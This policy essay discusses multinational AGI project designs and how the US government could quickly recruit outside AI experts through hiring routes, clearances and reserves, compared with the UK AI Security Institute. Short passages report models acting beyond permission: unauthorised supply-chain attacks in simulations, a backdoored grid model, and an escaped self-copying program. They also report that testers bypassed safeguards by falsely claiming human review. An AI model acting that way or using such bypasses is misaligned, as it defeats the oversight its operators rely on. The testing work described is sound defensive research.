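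In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose that a single institution develop advanced AI while its members enforce a global ban on anyone else doing so. This is probably the slowest of the three plans to negotiate, because every country capable of frontier training would have to accept the ban or be forced to. The paper sets aside whether such a ban is politically feasible. Once the ban was in force, however, the institution could take its time, because nobody else would be allowed to build AGI first.

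"Intelsat for AGI" falls between the two. It would also ban training outside the project, but it could start with nine countries and use rewards and trade restrictions to bring in others. But those nine would have to shut down a large part of a private industry, which no founder of Intelsat had to do.

### Objections to the Intelsat design

MacAskill tentatively thinks his plan is feasible and desirable, but he is sure many of the details are wrong and doesn't currently plan to develop it further. He worries that such an organisation would be very unusual, make worse decisions than well-regulated private companies, and concentrate too much power.

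A bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors, or be too slow to deal with a dangerous model. To avoid this, he proposes letting the United States make most decisions and leaving the technical work to a contractor. Members would still have to agree on when to deploy each model, and the draft treaty has no equivalent of Intelsat's 60-day rule for breaking a deadlock.

This answer makes American dominance worse. MacAskill admits that his founding group is unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world's population, but he thinks the United States would otherwise probably develop AGI without any partners. That is a good reason to accept an American majority on ordinary decisions, but it doesn't justify a voting rule that could let the United States make the major ones alone too.

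China's absence could lead to a race or even a war. MacAskill would invite it to buy a stake, but not to be a founder, because he assumes that the United States would refuse. If China only agreed to stop frontier training, he would still offer it profits and security promises. But to join, China would have to accept checks on its AI companies in return for a small minority of the votes. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival system in 1971, which remained small. The Soviet Union was far behind in satellite communications, whereas China's best laboratories are at or near the AI frontier, so a Chinese rival would be much more dangerous to the project.

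Adding countries also gives spies more places to steal the weights from. Keeping the founding group small would help, as would strict security rules for every contractor and host country. Non-members would have less reason to steal a model if they already shared in its benefits. Splitting the encrypted weights protects them in storage, but with current methods a data centre must decrypt them to run the model. Partners can also spy on each other, as the United States did at the San Francisco conference when it intercepted other delegations' cables to learn their negotiating positions.

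## How a government hires outside experts, and where it is slow

The United States would probably hire an existing company to build AGI, whether it acted alone or with allies. It would still need experts of its own to test the models, check what the company tells officials and advise on when to stop a training run. Most people with these skills work for companies, universities and non-profit groups.

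O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), examine how the government could bring such people in quickly for a limited time, which they call surge capacity. Their report is a joint product of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which ran the AIR-10 workshop, the research group Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI. It describes seven crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years:

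- **Defence:** A company's model works out secrets about spy satellites from public sources, or a military warning system raises false alarms and skips the human checks.
- **Computer security:** A hostile state activates a hidden backdoor in a model that protects the power grid, or an American espionage program escapes during a test and copies itself across networks.
- **Biological and chemical weapons:** Hackers publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design, an attacker tricks a model into helping to create a pathogen, or an AI agent designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

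The Hugging Face attack was a mild version of the escaped-program scenario. In each scenario, AI experts would have to find the cause, contain the damage and check whether other systems have the same fault. The government employs few such experts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, had just over 20 staff in 2025.

### From a frontier laboratory to a government desk

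Suppose a federal agency wants a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities at a frontier laboratory, and she is willing to join the agency for a few months.

An agency first has to find the right expert, and according to O'Brien and colleagues, the government has no complete list even of the AI security experts who already hold clearances. Hiring managers often know too little about AI to judge candidates, and those who look for advanced degrees may reject a good independent researcher who has only a bachelor's degree. Agencies have also been shrinking. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) expected about 317,000 federal employees to leave in 2025, while a freeze limited hiring to mission-critical roles. OPM has since told agencies to prioritize technology in their 2027 staffing plans, according to FEDmanager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning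 Guidance*.

Next, the agency chooses a legal route. The ordinary one requires a public vacancy notice and follows government-wide eligibility rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains. According to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, hiring took an average of 101 days in fiscal year 2024, and the target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. Several special routes avoid the usual competition, but O'Brien and colleagues find that even these routinely take three to six months. The special routes therefore don't seem to be much faster in practice, although the figures are not strictly comparable because OPM's is an official average across many kinds of jobs and the other is an estimate for unusual appointments.

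OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) tells agency leaders to plan hiring every quarter and provides for a review of selections. Quarterly plans are useful for a recruitment drive that officials can foresee, but less useful in a crisis.

The agency then sets the researcher's pay. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, stopped at $195,200 in 2025. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Bonuses can raise a federal employee's total pay to at most $250,600, unless OPM approves higher pay for a critical position.

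The gap matters less for a short stay. An outside expert on the maximum consultant's rate of about $163,000 would earn $337,000 a year less than an engineer on $500,000. Over 30 of the year's 260 working days, the difference is:

337,000 × 30 / 260 ≈ $39,000

If the agency expects her to serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, it can make her a special government employee. Her company may then cover the difference between her government pay and her normal salary, and somewhat looser ethics rules would apply to her.

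The agency's ethics lawyers still have to check her finances. Much of her wealth is probably in company shares or rights to receive them, which can create a conflict of interest even if she can't sell them yet. The lawyers have to decide which tasks she can't work on because of these holdings and whether she needs a waiver.

The security clearance is usually the slowest step. Investigators interview relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a Secret clearance takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of especially restricted intelligence, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Illegal drug use in the past year often disqualifies an applicant, even if the drug was marijuana and the state allows it. Agencies differ in how they treat older use.

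Interim clearances can save several months, and one interviewee said the Department of Defense had begun issuing them within days or weeks. But some agencies restrict them so heavily that their holders can do little useful work.

Finally, the researcher needs a badge, a computer and access to the agency's systems, which normally take a few weeks to get. If she later moves to another agency, that agency may take weeks or months to accept the clearance she already has.

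### The main routes and what they allow

The table compares the routes, with pay limits for 2025. Special government employee is a status that an agency can add to some of the other routes.

| Route | Speed | Pay | Length of service | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Agency and lender agree who pays | 2 years, with one extension of up to 2 more | Excludes for-profit companies |
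| Expert or consultant | Potentially quick, but needs internal review | About $163,000 a year at most, or unpaid | No limit for occasional work | Cannot do regular employees' work |
| Schedule A, "critical hiring need" | Usually weeks or months, possibly days | General Schedule | 30 days, plus 30 more if essential | Very short |
| Direct hire | A few days in rare cases, before clearance | Usually General Schedule | Temporary or permanent | Needs a public notice |
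| Special government employee | Depends on the hiring route | Can keep outside salary | Up to 130 days in 365 | Still subject to the main conflict rules |
| Prearranged contract | Weeks to 2 months per order | Set by the contract | Set by the contract | Takes months or more to set up |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre lend an employee to an agency. The lender can pay the whole salary, so the expert may cost the government almost nothing. But the Act excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. The lender can also end the arrangement at any time, and will be most tempted to do so in a crisis, when it needs its experts too.

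An agency can hire experts and consultants from anywhere, including frontier laboratories, but it is not allowed to give them work that its regular employees do. An agency that already has a small team of model testers might therefore have trouble expanding it this way.

Schedule A is a group of exceptions to ordinary competitive hiring. The exception for a "critical hiring need" can cover work that an agency's own staff already do. Another lets university faculty serve for up to 130 working days a year. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can create a new exception for AI crises without asking Congress, but it can't raise pay limits set by law.

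Direct hire lets an agency skip the formal ranking of candidates. According to Mahmood, OPM has authorised it for technical AI roles through 2028. It suits longer appointments better than a sudden crisis because the agency still has to advertise the job and give some displaced federal workers priority.

An agency can agree on terms with several companies in advance, then order their experts' services when it needs them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency signs contracts like this before disasters. An agency can also redirect people who already work for it under another contract, if that contract allows it. When the need is urgent, it can sign a new contract without full competition, but it still has to find a suitable company and negotiate.

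Contractors can investigate a faulty model and advise officials, but they can't make government decisions or direct federal employees. The agency must also have enough in-house expertise to evaluate their work. These rules would also apply if the government hired a company to build AIR-10, so it would still need its own experts.

The time limits on these routes suit a short crisis better than a long project. A special government employee can normally serve at most 130 of the 260 working days in a year, so covering one full-time job takes two people.

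### Fifty experts from a standing start

Suppose the government needs 50 outside experts with Top Secret clearances. The next table uses three months for hiring, six months for clearance and three weeks for equipment and access, all near the low end of O'Brien and colleagues' estimates. The other times are assumptions.

| Step | Standing start | Cleared in advance | Already in a reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
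| Find and select the experts | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | Done |
| Hire them by a special route | 13 weeks | 13 weeks | Done |
| Check conflicts of interest | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Grant clearances | 26 weeks | Done | Done |
| Provide badges, computers and access | 3 weeks | 3 weeks | Done |
| Brief them on the crisis | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |
| **Total** | **48 weeks** | **22 weeks** | **2 weeks** |

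Clearing experts in advance cuts the wait by more than half, but if they still have to go through hiring, they arrive five months later. A reserve saves much more time because nearly every step is done beforehand. Conflict-of-interest checks still take a week, since nobody knows which companies a crisis will involve until it begins.

A determined government would not do these steps one after another. If it started hiring, conflict checks and clearances together as soon as it had selected the experts, the total would depend on the slowest of the three, the clearances:

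3 + 26 + 3 + 1 = 33 weeks

If it could also hire everyone under Schedule A in two weeks and give them interim clearances in four, the total would be:

3 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 11 weeks

A government that started three months before AIR-10 would then have its experts at work about two weeks before the system was finished. This is optimistic, because 50 urgent clearance cases could overwhelm the people who process them, and an interim clearance might not give access to the systems the experts need.

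Clearing a reserve of experts is cheap. A first-time Top Secret clearance costs a little over $5,000, so clearing 50 people would cost slightly more than $250,000. But some members won't be able to leave their jobs when the government calls them up. If one in three can't, the government needs 75 members to get 50. It also has to keep their clearances valid, recheck their finances and add people with new skills as the technology changes.

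### How to make the system faster

O'Brien and colleagues conclude that existing routes are too slow and limited to provide enough outside experts in a crisis. They make six recommendations:

1. Agencies should list the AI security experts they already have, with their skills and clearances.
2. The government should create a national reserve of experts whom it has already cleared.
3. Agencies should add crisis clauses to contracts and keep some contractors on retainer.
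4. Congress should create a special hiring power for AI security experts, or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to for-profit companies.
5. Agencies should speed up clearances and apply consistent standards to past drug use.
6. Agencies should recruit hiring managers who understand AI and train the ones they have.

The reserve is the only recommendation they think might be enough by itself. Members would keep their normal jobs, train together perhaps twice a year and have job protection like military reservists. Without the training, experts from different organisations would meet for the first time in a crisis and not know who was in charge.

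O'Brien and colleagues do not settle who should run the reserve. The White House could attract good people, but the next president might abandon the programme. The Department of Energy has many scientists but does not specialise in emergencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has AI expertise, but its team is small and busy. The Department of Homeland Security has the most relevant emergency powers. However, several researchers at frontier companies said they would be less willing to join if that department ran the reserve, because of its bureaucracy and its other work.

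The evidence that a new system is needed comes mainly from legal analysis, interviews and hiring times in ordinary conditions. In an emergency, officials could put other work aside and hire faster. But the legal limits on who may serve would still apply, and thorough background checks would take time.

Similar ideas also have political support. Mahmood, whose brief strongly supports the Trump administration, recommends creating a part-time reserve of special government employees and letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on flexible pay. NSPM-11, Trump's June memorandum, also includes a reserve.

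### Experts with a stake in the laboratories

Experts hired through a faster process could still have conflicts of interest. Federal criminal law bars all federal employees, including special government employees, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer. A researcher with Anthropic shares could probably not help decide whether Anthropic's training run should continue. A decision about OpenAI's training run could also be a problem if stopping it would clearly benefit Anthropic.

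Her findings could change the value of her shares by far more than her government pay. If she owns $5 million in shares and her findings move the price by 10%, she would gain or lose $500,000, more than 25 times what a consultant on the maximum federal rate earns in 30 working days.

Selling the shares would remove that interest, but most people wouldn't want to do that for a few weeks of public service. The agency could instead grant a waiver or keep her away from certain information and decisions. That may work if she is tracing a backdoor in a power grid, but it would be much harder if she were judging whether a frontier model is safe.

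Hiring her as a contractor would avoid most of the personal conflict rules, but she would still have the same shares and the same reason to protect their value. Rules on organisational conflicts apply to contractors, but they mainly prevent a company from using one contract to gain an unfair advantage in winning others.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller in a crisis because the experts serve briefly and do technical work. This is reasonable for most of their seven scenarios but less convincing for a government-led AGI project, where a technical finding about safety could halt a training run worth billions of dollars. There, the government could have company staff explain how a model works and leave the final judgement to people without a financial stake. Universities, non-profits and national laboratories have only a few such people.

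The rules can also discourage people who don't want to profit from their service. A former official can never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter that she worked on substantially while in office. MIT interprets this cautiously and tells staff returning from government that they can't work on the same matter at all. A researcher might reasonably fear that a few weeks in government would keep her from working on an important part of her field.

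### Experts from other countries

Only US citizens can obtain a normal American security clearance, which excludes much of the AI workforce. In 2022, non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates from American universities. Some foreign-born researchers later become citizens and can apply, though investigators will look at their foreign contacts.

Schedule A lets agencies hire non-citizens in some cases when no qualified citizen is available, and the government can give foreigners limited access to classified information. These exceptions are unlikely to be enough to bring in dozens of people quickly. The government could keep more of the work unclassified, so that foreign experts could examine a model without seeing intelligence about who had attacked it. But it might be unwilling to do this with the most capable models, which it briefly barred all foreign nationals from using in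 June 2026.

A multilateral project would need a broader solution, because its members would expect their own citizens to work on it and inspect it. The simplest arrangement would be for each government to clear its own people and accept the others' clearances. American agencies already struggle to accept clearances from one another, so the governments would need to agree on common standards well before the project began.

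Relying on another country's checks also has risks. During the Second World War, the United States accepted British assurances about the scientists Britain sent to work on the atomic bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Even a good agreement among members would not cover everyone the project needs. Many researchers in American laboratories come from India and China, and neither country is among the nine founders in MacAskill's plan. The members would have to clear these people individually, limit them to less sensitive work, or do without them.

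The British system is somewhat more open to foreigners. Many civil service jobs are open to Irish and Commonwealth citizens, including Indians, and to some other Europeans. British vetting also depends heavily on how long someone has lived in the country. The standard check for secret work usually requires about five years of residence, and the highest level about ten. An Indian researcher who has lived in London for six years might be able to do secret work for the British government, while an equally qualified Indian in San Francisco could not get a normal American clearance. But Britain reserves some sensitive posts for its own nationals, and Chinese citizens generally cannot join its civil service.

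Britain also has a simpler way to make short appointments. Departments normally have to recruit through open competition, but they can appoint people for up to two years without one, or borrow them from companies and universities. This could help a government in a hurry because one general exception covers many kinds of specialist. Experts would still have to wait for vetting, and those on loan from an AI company would still have a reason to favour that company.

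## What reserves and recruitment drives have delivered

In theory, a government that starts from nothing will wait months for outside experts, and recent American recruitment drives have been about that slow. The main exception is the Second World War, when the United States put thousands of scientists to work within a few years.

### How the United States mobilised scientists in wartime

In June 1940, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed a committee to organise military research. President Roosevelt approved it in a meeting of about 15 minutes. A year later the committee became part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $500 million during the war.

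The contracts made this speed possible. Bush's agency paid universities and companies to do the research and built hardly any laboratories of its own. The universities and companies recruited the scientists, so most of them never went through federal hiring. Universities recovered their costs and overheads but made no profit.

The largest academic contractor was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose Radiation Laboratory developed radar. The laboratory opened in November 1940 with a few dozen physicists, and by early January they had a crude radar set picking up echoes from buildings across the river. By 1945 it had nearly 4,000 staff.

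The Manhattan Project used contracts too. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army at first wanted the Los Alamos scientists to become officers, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director, even ordered a lieutenant colonel's uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists he badly wanted to recruit, objected to military control, and the Army agreed to a civilian laboratory.

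Los Alamos had about 3,500 residents at the end of 1943, including families, and about 5,700 a year later. The Manhattan Project as a whole employed about 129,000 people at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after the Army took charge, and about 100,000 a year later. About 84,500 of the 129,000 were construction workers, so the total is weak evidence of how quickly a government can find experts.

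Several of the conditions behind this speed no longer hold:

- The country was at war for most of the period, and scientists who did military research could often avoid the draft.
- Most of the physicists worked at universities, which had no radar or bomb business to protect. Today's leading AI researchers work for companies that compete with each other, and many own shares in them.
- Academics at Los Alamos earned roughly what their universities had paid them. A federal salary today is a large pay cut for a frontier researcher.
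- The Army often put people to work before it had settled doubts about them. Oppenheimer had been running Los Alamos for months when the project's commander ordered his clearance in July 1943, over the objections of security officers. Enrico Fermi was still a citizen of Italy, an enemy country, when he started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942.

A government could still copy Bush's contracts, and hiring an AI company would bring in a whole research team at once. But unlike Bush's contractors, an AI company has a commercial product whose release depends on its findings, so the government would need other people to judge its work.

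Most of the wartime scientists left as soon as they could. The Radiation Laboratory closed at the end of 1945, and many senior researchers left Los Alamos within months of Japan's surrender. Los Alamos retained enough people to continue because the University of California kept running it and the government kept funding it.

### A digital reserve that Congress never created

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress set up in 2018, proposed a civilian version of the military reserve in its final report of March 2021. Members of a National Reserve Digital Corps would keep their normal jobs and work for the government for at least 38 days a year as advisers, instructors or developers. The figure matches a military reservist's traditional commitment of one weekend a month and two weeks a year:

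12 × 2 + 14 = 38 days

This is enough for training and short projects, but it covers little of a long crisis. Suppose the government needed 50 experts working full time for the last three months before AIR-10, or about 65 working days. If members served only the minimum, it would need:

50 × 65 / 38 ≈ 86 members

Members of Congress introduced bills for a similar corps in 2021 and 2023, but none became law, so no agency had a budget for the corps and employers had no duty to hold members' jobs open. The idea probably stalled partly because a reserve costs money every year and its benefits are hard to see until a crisis comes.

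### The AI Talent Surge of 2023 and 2024

President Biden instead used an executive order in October 2023 to launch a National AI Talent Surge, which relied on existing agencies and fellowships. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) gives the surge's results for the first five months.

| Route | Change in AI applicants | Hires, November 2023 to March 2024 | Planned hires, April to August 2024 |
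|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies hiring directly | About +200% | More than 150 | Not given |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows (senior, one year) | +604% | 21 | 13 |
| US Digital Corps (early career, two years) | +176% | 0 | 52 |
| US Digital Service (senior) | +2,325% | 1 | 7 |

The US Digital Service had the largest rise in applicants but hired one AI specialist. Plenty of people wanted to join, so most of the delay came from the government. More recent programmes also have more applicants than places. NobleReach, a non-profit that places young technologists in public service, had 250 applicants for 20 places in its first year and 3,000 applicants two years later, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*.

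The total of about 172 also overstates the number of AI experts, because it covers "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which include lawyers, product managers and recruiters. The most ambitious project was an AI Corps of 50 technologists at the Department of Homeland Security, for work such as border security and air travel. None of this hiring was for frontier training runs. Even so, agencies reported that they needed over 350 more people than the 500 or so they planned to hire by September 2025. These figures exclude the Department of Defense, which had much larger plans.

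By October 2024 the White House counted more than 250 hires. There is no public count of how many stayed, but conditions for keeping them were poor. President Trump revoked Biden's order the day he took office in January 2025. Within weeks, agencies began dismissing probationary employees, who included many recent recruits. Trump also made the US Digital Service the base for DOGE, his cost-cutting drive, and 21 of its staff resigned together in February.

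One research group at the tax agency also reported losing 63 people in 2025 who had worked on AI at least part of the time, according to a government audit cited by MeriTalk. They weren't necessarily Talent Surge recruits, but their departures show how quickly an agency can lose AI skills.

The Digital Corps did better, graduating its largest class of fellows so far in July 2026 (Robles 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, so that class probably started in the summer of 2024, during the surge. At least some of Biden's recruits seem to have stayed and completed their terms under Trump.

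### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration started a recruitment drive of its own. The US Tech Force places early-career engineers in agencies for two years, and OPM, the federal personnel office, handles applications centrally so that agencies don't have to run their own searches. The first group was supposed to have 1,000 people. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports how many had started work.

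| Month in 2026 | Months since launch | Engineers at work |
|---|---|---|
| May | 5 | 10 |
| June | 6 | About 60 |
| November | 11 | About 500 |

By May, OPM had hired about 200 people, but only 10 had started. Selecting candidates centrally had not removed the wait between getting a job offer and starting work. The Department of Energy's chief information officer complained about lengthy onboarding, and another official blamed federal law's preference for veterans.

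Hiring then sped up considerably, with about 440 engineers starting in the five months between June and November, or 88 a month. At that rate the Tech Force would reach its goal around May 2027, some 17 months after launch. OPM is trying to speed up the first stage by having software interview applicants, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*. That may shorten the search, but it won't speed up badges or clearances.

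In June, the Pentagon opened a branch of the programme called War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). OPM's director has promised more branches for particular departments (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). But the recruits are mostly general software engineers early in their careers, and the White House describes their job as securing government systems. They could free more experienced staff to work on AI, but few of the recruits could themselves judge whether to stop a frontier training run.

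Their arrival also has to be weighed against departures. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first months of Trump's second term. By November 2026 it had added over 200 people to critical roles and expected 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In September about 250 prospective recruits were still waiting for security clearances. The homeland security secretary thought that replacing the lost staff could take a year.

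### Executives in uniform

The Army brought in a few senior people more quickly. In June 2025 it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology.

Each of the four officers was to serve about 120 hours a year, so together they would give the Army about 480 hours, the equivalent of one full-time employee for 12 weeks. In that time they can explain how the industry works and introduce officials to the right people, but they can't run a testing programme. When they joined, three of them worked for companies that sell to the military, so the Army has to keep them away from decisions that affect their employers.

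The AI Talent Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, addresses ordinary hiring, which is slower. It would help agencies set up specialist teams to recruit AI staff, so that people who understand the work could assess candidates. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had become law.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

Trump ordered a reserve of outside experts on 5 June 2026, five years after the commission's proposal, in one paragraph of his national security memorandum on AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives OPM's director 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government, who would help with AI national security issues as needed. The deadline was 3 October.

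OPM could meet that deadline by holding a few meetings, since the order requires it only to begin. The order sets no number of members, date for enrolling the first one or length of service, and it provides no money. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is more definite, describing the memorandum as "establishing" a reserve of top experts.

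The first details became public on 1 December, when OPM briefly put a draft recruitment website online. *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026) relays a report by The Washington Sun, which obtained screenshots. Members would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, including on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. Most would probably be special government employees. An OPM spokesperson confirmed that staff had published the draft by mistake and that it reflected Trump's June order.

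The draft suggests nobody had joined by early December, six months after the order. OPM was still preparing to invite applications and working with ethics officials on conflict-of-interest rules.

Applicants would have to be US citizens with security clearances. If they must already hold clearances, OPM can avoid the slowest step in hiring, but it excludes most of the people who build frontier models. The reserve would then draw heavily on defence contractors, former officials and national laboratory staff. If OPM sponsors new clearances, the pool is much larger, but the first members who need one might not be ready until the second half of 2027.

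Officials also said that members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. That rule is sensible for tracing a fault in a military system, but in a crisis at a frontier laboratory it would exclude the people who know the model best.

Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a temporary "band aid", according to Wolfram. A reserve can add to a permanent team much more easily than it can replace one. An agency without skilled staff of its own may not notice a problem in time to call the reserve, or know what to ask it.

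### Whether a reserve needs a law

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to establish the reserve in law. In ARI's *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, Jacqueline Viteznik calls the Strategic Reserve the least durable of the government's recent measures on AI talent, although it is the only one specifically about AI. It has no budget of its own, and the next president could cancel it. She proposes using the annual defence bill to create a standing pool of experts whose security clearances the government would process in advance. The bill would give the pool both money and legal authority.

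ARI also wants a separate pay scale for national security AI staff, as Congress has already allowed for some cyber specialists. The House's draft defence bill for 2027 is more modest. It includes one trial to bring the Tech Force into the Pentagon and another to recruit people quickly in critical technologies, with AI listed first. Viteznik objects that a time-limited trial is not a commitment.

Another argument for a statute is that it can protect reservists' jobs. A president can tell agencies to enrol reservists but can't make private employers give them their jobs back. Congress can, and in 2022 it extended that protection to Federal Emergency Management Agency reservists, who work in disasters. An AI company will be reluctant to release its best safety researcher during a crisis, so job protection could decide whether reservists come when the government calls.

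But a law does not guarantee that the experts will be there. CISA, a statutory agency, still lost a third of its staff in months. Congress can also fail to pass a law, as it did with the digital corps. It would make sense to start the reserve under the existing order and pass a law later, because members who join in 2027 will be more useful than members who join a better-designed reserve in 2029.

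### How Britain staffed its AI Security Institute

Britain built a permanent team and has no reserve of this kind. The idea came from a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the new taskforce that June, its department employed one frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became an institute in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

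By May 2024 AISI had over 30 technical staff, and it now has more than 100, several times the entire 2025 staff of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI recruited several of its leaders from frontier laboratories. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI. Between them, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. All three joined in the institute's first year or so and were still there in 2026, after the government had changed and the institute had been renamed.

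AISI can't match what the laboratories pay. It adds a "technical talent allowance" to the normal civil service salary, and in 2025 it advertised technical packages of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about $190,000, less than half the median for software engineers at American AI companies. The allowance narrows the gap, but recruits must also have had reasons other than pay to join. AISI gives them substantial computing power and early access to unreleased models from several companies, which no single laboratory could offer.

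For technical jobs, AISI also accepts almost all nationalities and sponsors visas, unlike most of the British civil service. Some roles need no security vetting, so a researcher from abroad can start on unclassified work and apply for vetting after living in Britain long enough. An American agency that requires a clearance before the first day can't hire people this way.

AISI's evaluations show that it can find problems in the most advanced models. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other systems rely on) without permission in simulations, and did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Simulations can't show how often this would happen in real use, but the finding gave officials a specific danger to ask OpenAI about.

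AISI's work also has a weakness in that it depends on companies to give it their models. In October 2026 it described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained, so even an experienced testing team may not have a fully secure place to examine a dangerous model.

### What goes with speed and retention

| Scheme | People at work | Time taken | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
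| MIT Radiation Laboratory | Nearly 4,000 | Under 5 years | Full time, until the war ended |
| AI Talent Surge | About 172 | 5 months | One year to permanent |
| Detachment 201 | 4 | Not comparable | About 15 days a year |
| US Tech Force | About 500 | 11 months | 2 years |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Apparently none | 6 months so far | On call |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 30 technical staff | About 11 months | Full time |

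The schemes recruited very different people, so comparing headcounts doesn't show which scheme delivered more. Five hundred young engineers are not obviously more valuable than 30 specialists in testing frontier models. There are also too few schemes to separate the effects of their individual features.

The quicker schemes tended to use an organisation that already existed. Bush used universities, and the Talent Surge used agencies with vacancies. The Tech Force had to create a central process first, and took five months to get even ten people working. The Radiation Laboratory and AISI also let at least some people start before a full security check, or without one.

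Retention seems to depend more on the institution than on the scheme's legal form. AISI has no statute of its own, but ministers of both parties kept funding it and its staff had a clear job. The Talent Surge spread its recruits across more than 15 agencies, under an order that one president signed and the next revoked. A fixed term may also help, since the Digital Corps fellows knew when they would finish. Part-time service lets people stay at their companies, but a member who serves 15 days a year will know little about the agency when a crisis begins.

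A permanent testing team with a reserve attached is therefore probably the most useful preparation for a government that might enter frontier development late. The team would know the models and run the exercises, and reservists would have someone to report to on their first day.

### Why testing takes fewer people than building

A testing team can be small. AISI has over 100 technical staff, while Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because many of Anthropic's employees sell or support its products. But AISI tests models from several companies, each of which needs its own staff to build them.

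Testers start with a model that somebody else has trained, so they don't have to gather the data, keep hundreds of thousands of chips running or work out why a training run has failed. They can reuse a good test of hacking ability on the next model from every company, although they have to make it harder as models improve.

The developer also does part of the work. According to Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*, Anthropic gave CAISI documents on its models' known weaknesses and safeguards. CAISI's testers found they could get around some of the safeguards just by claiming that a person had already reviewed a request. Working with OpenAI, they found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. A small team found these problems, and the companies' much larger staffs could then fix them.

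One serious flaw is enough to justify stopping a model's release, so a government that starts late with 50 good testers might find a reason to halt a training run. Those testers could not finish the run themselves, because a builder has to make the whole system work. They would also have trouble assuring a president that it was safe to continue. Showing that a model is safe is much harder for a small team than finding a flaw, because the dangerous behaviour may be something nobody tested.
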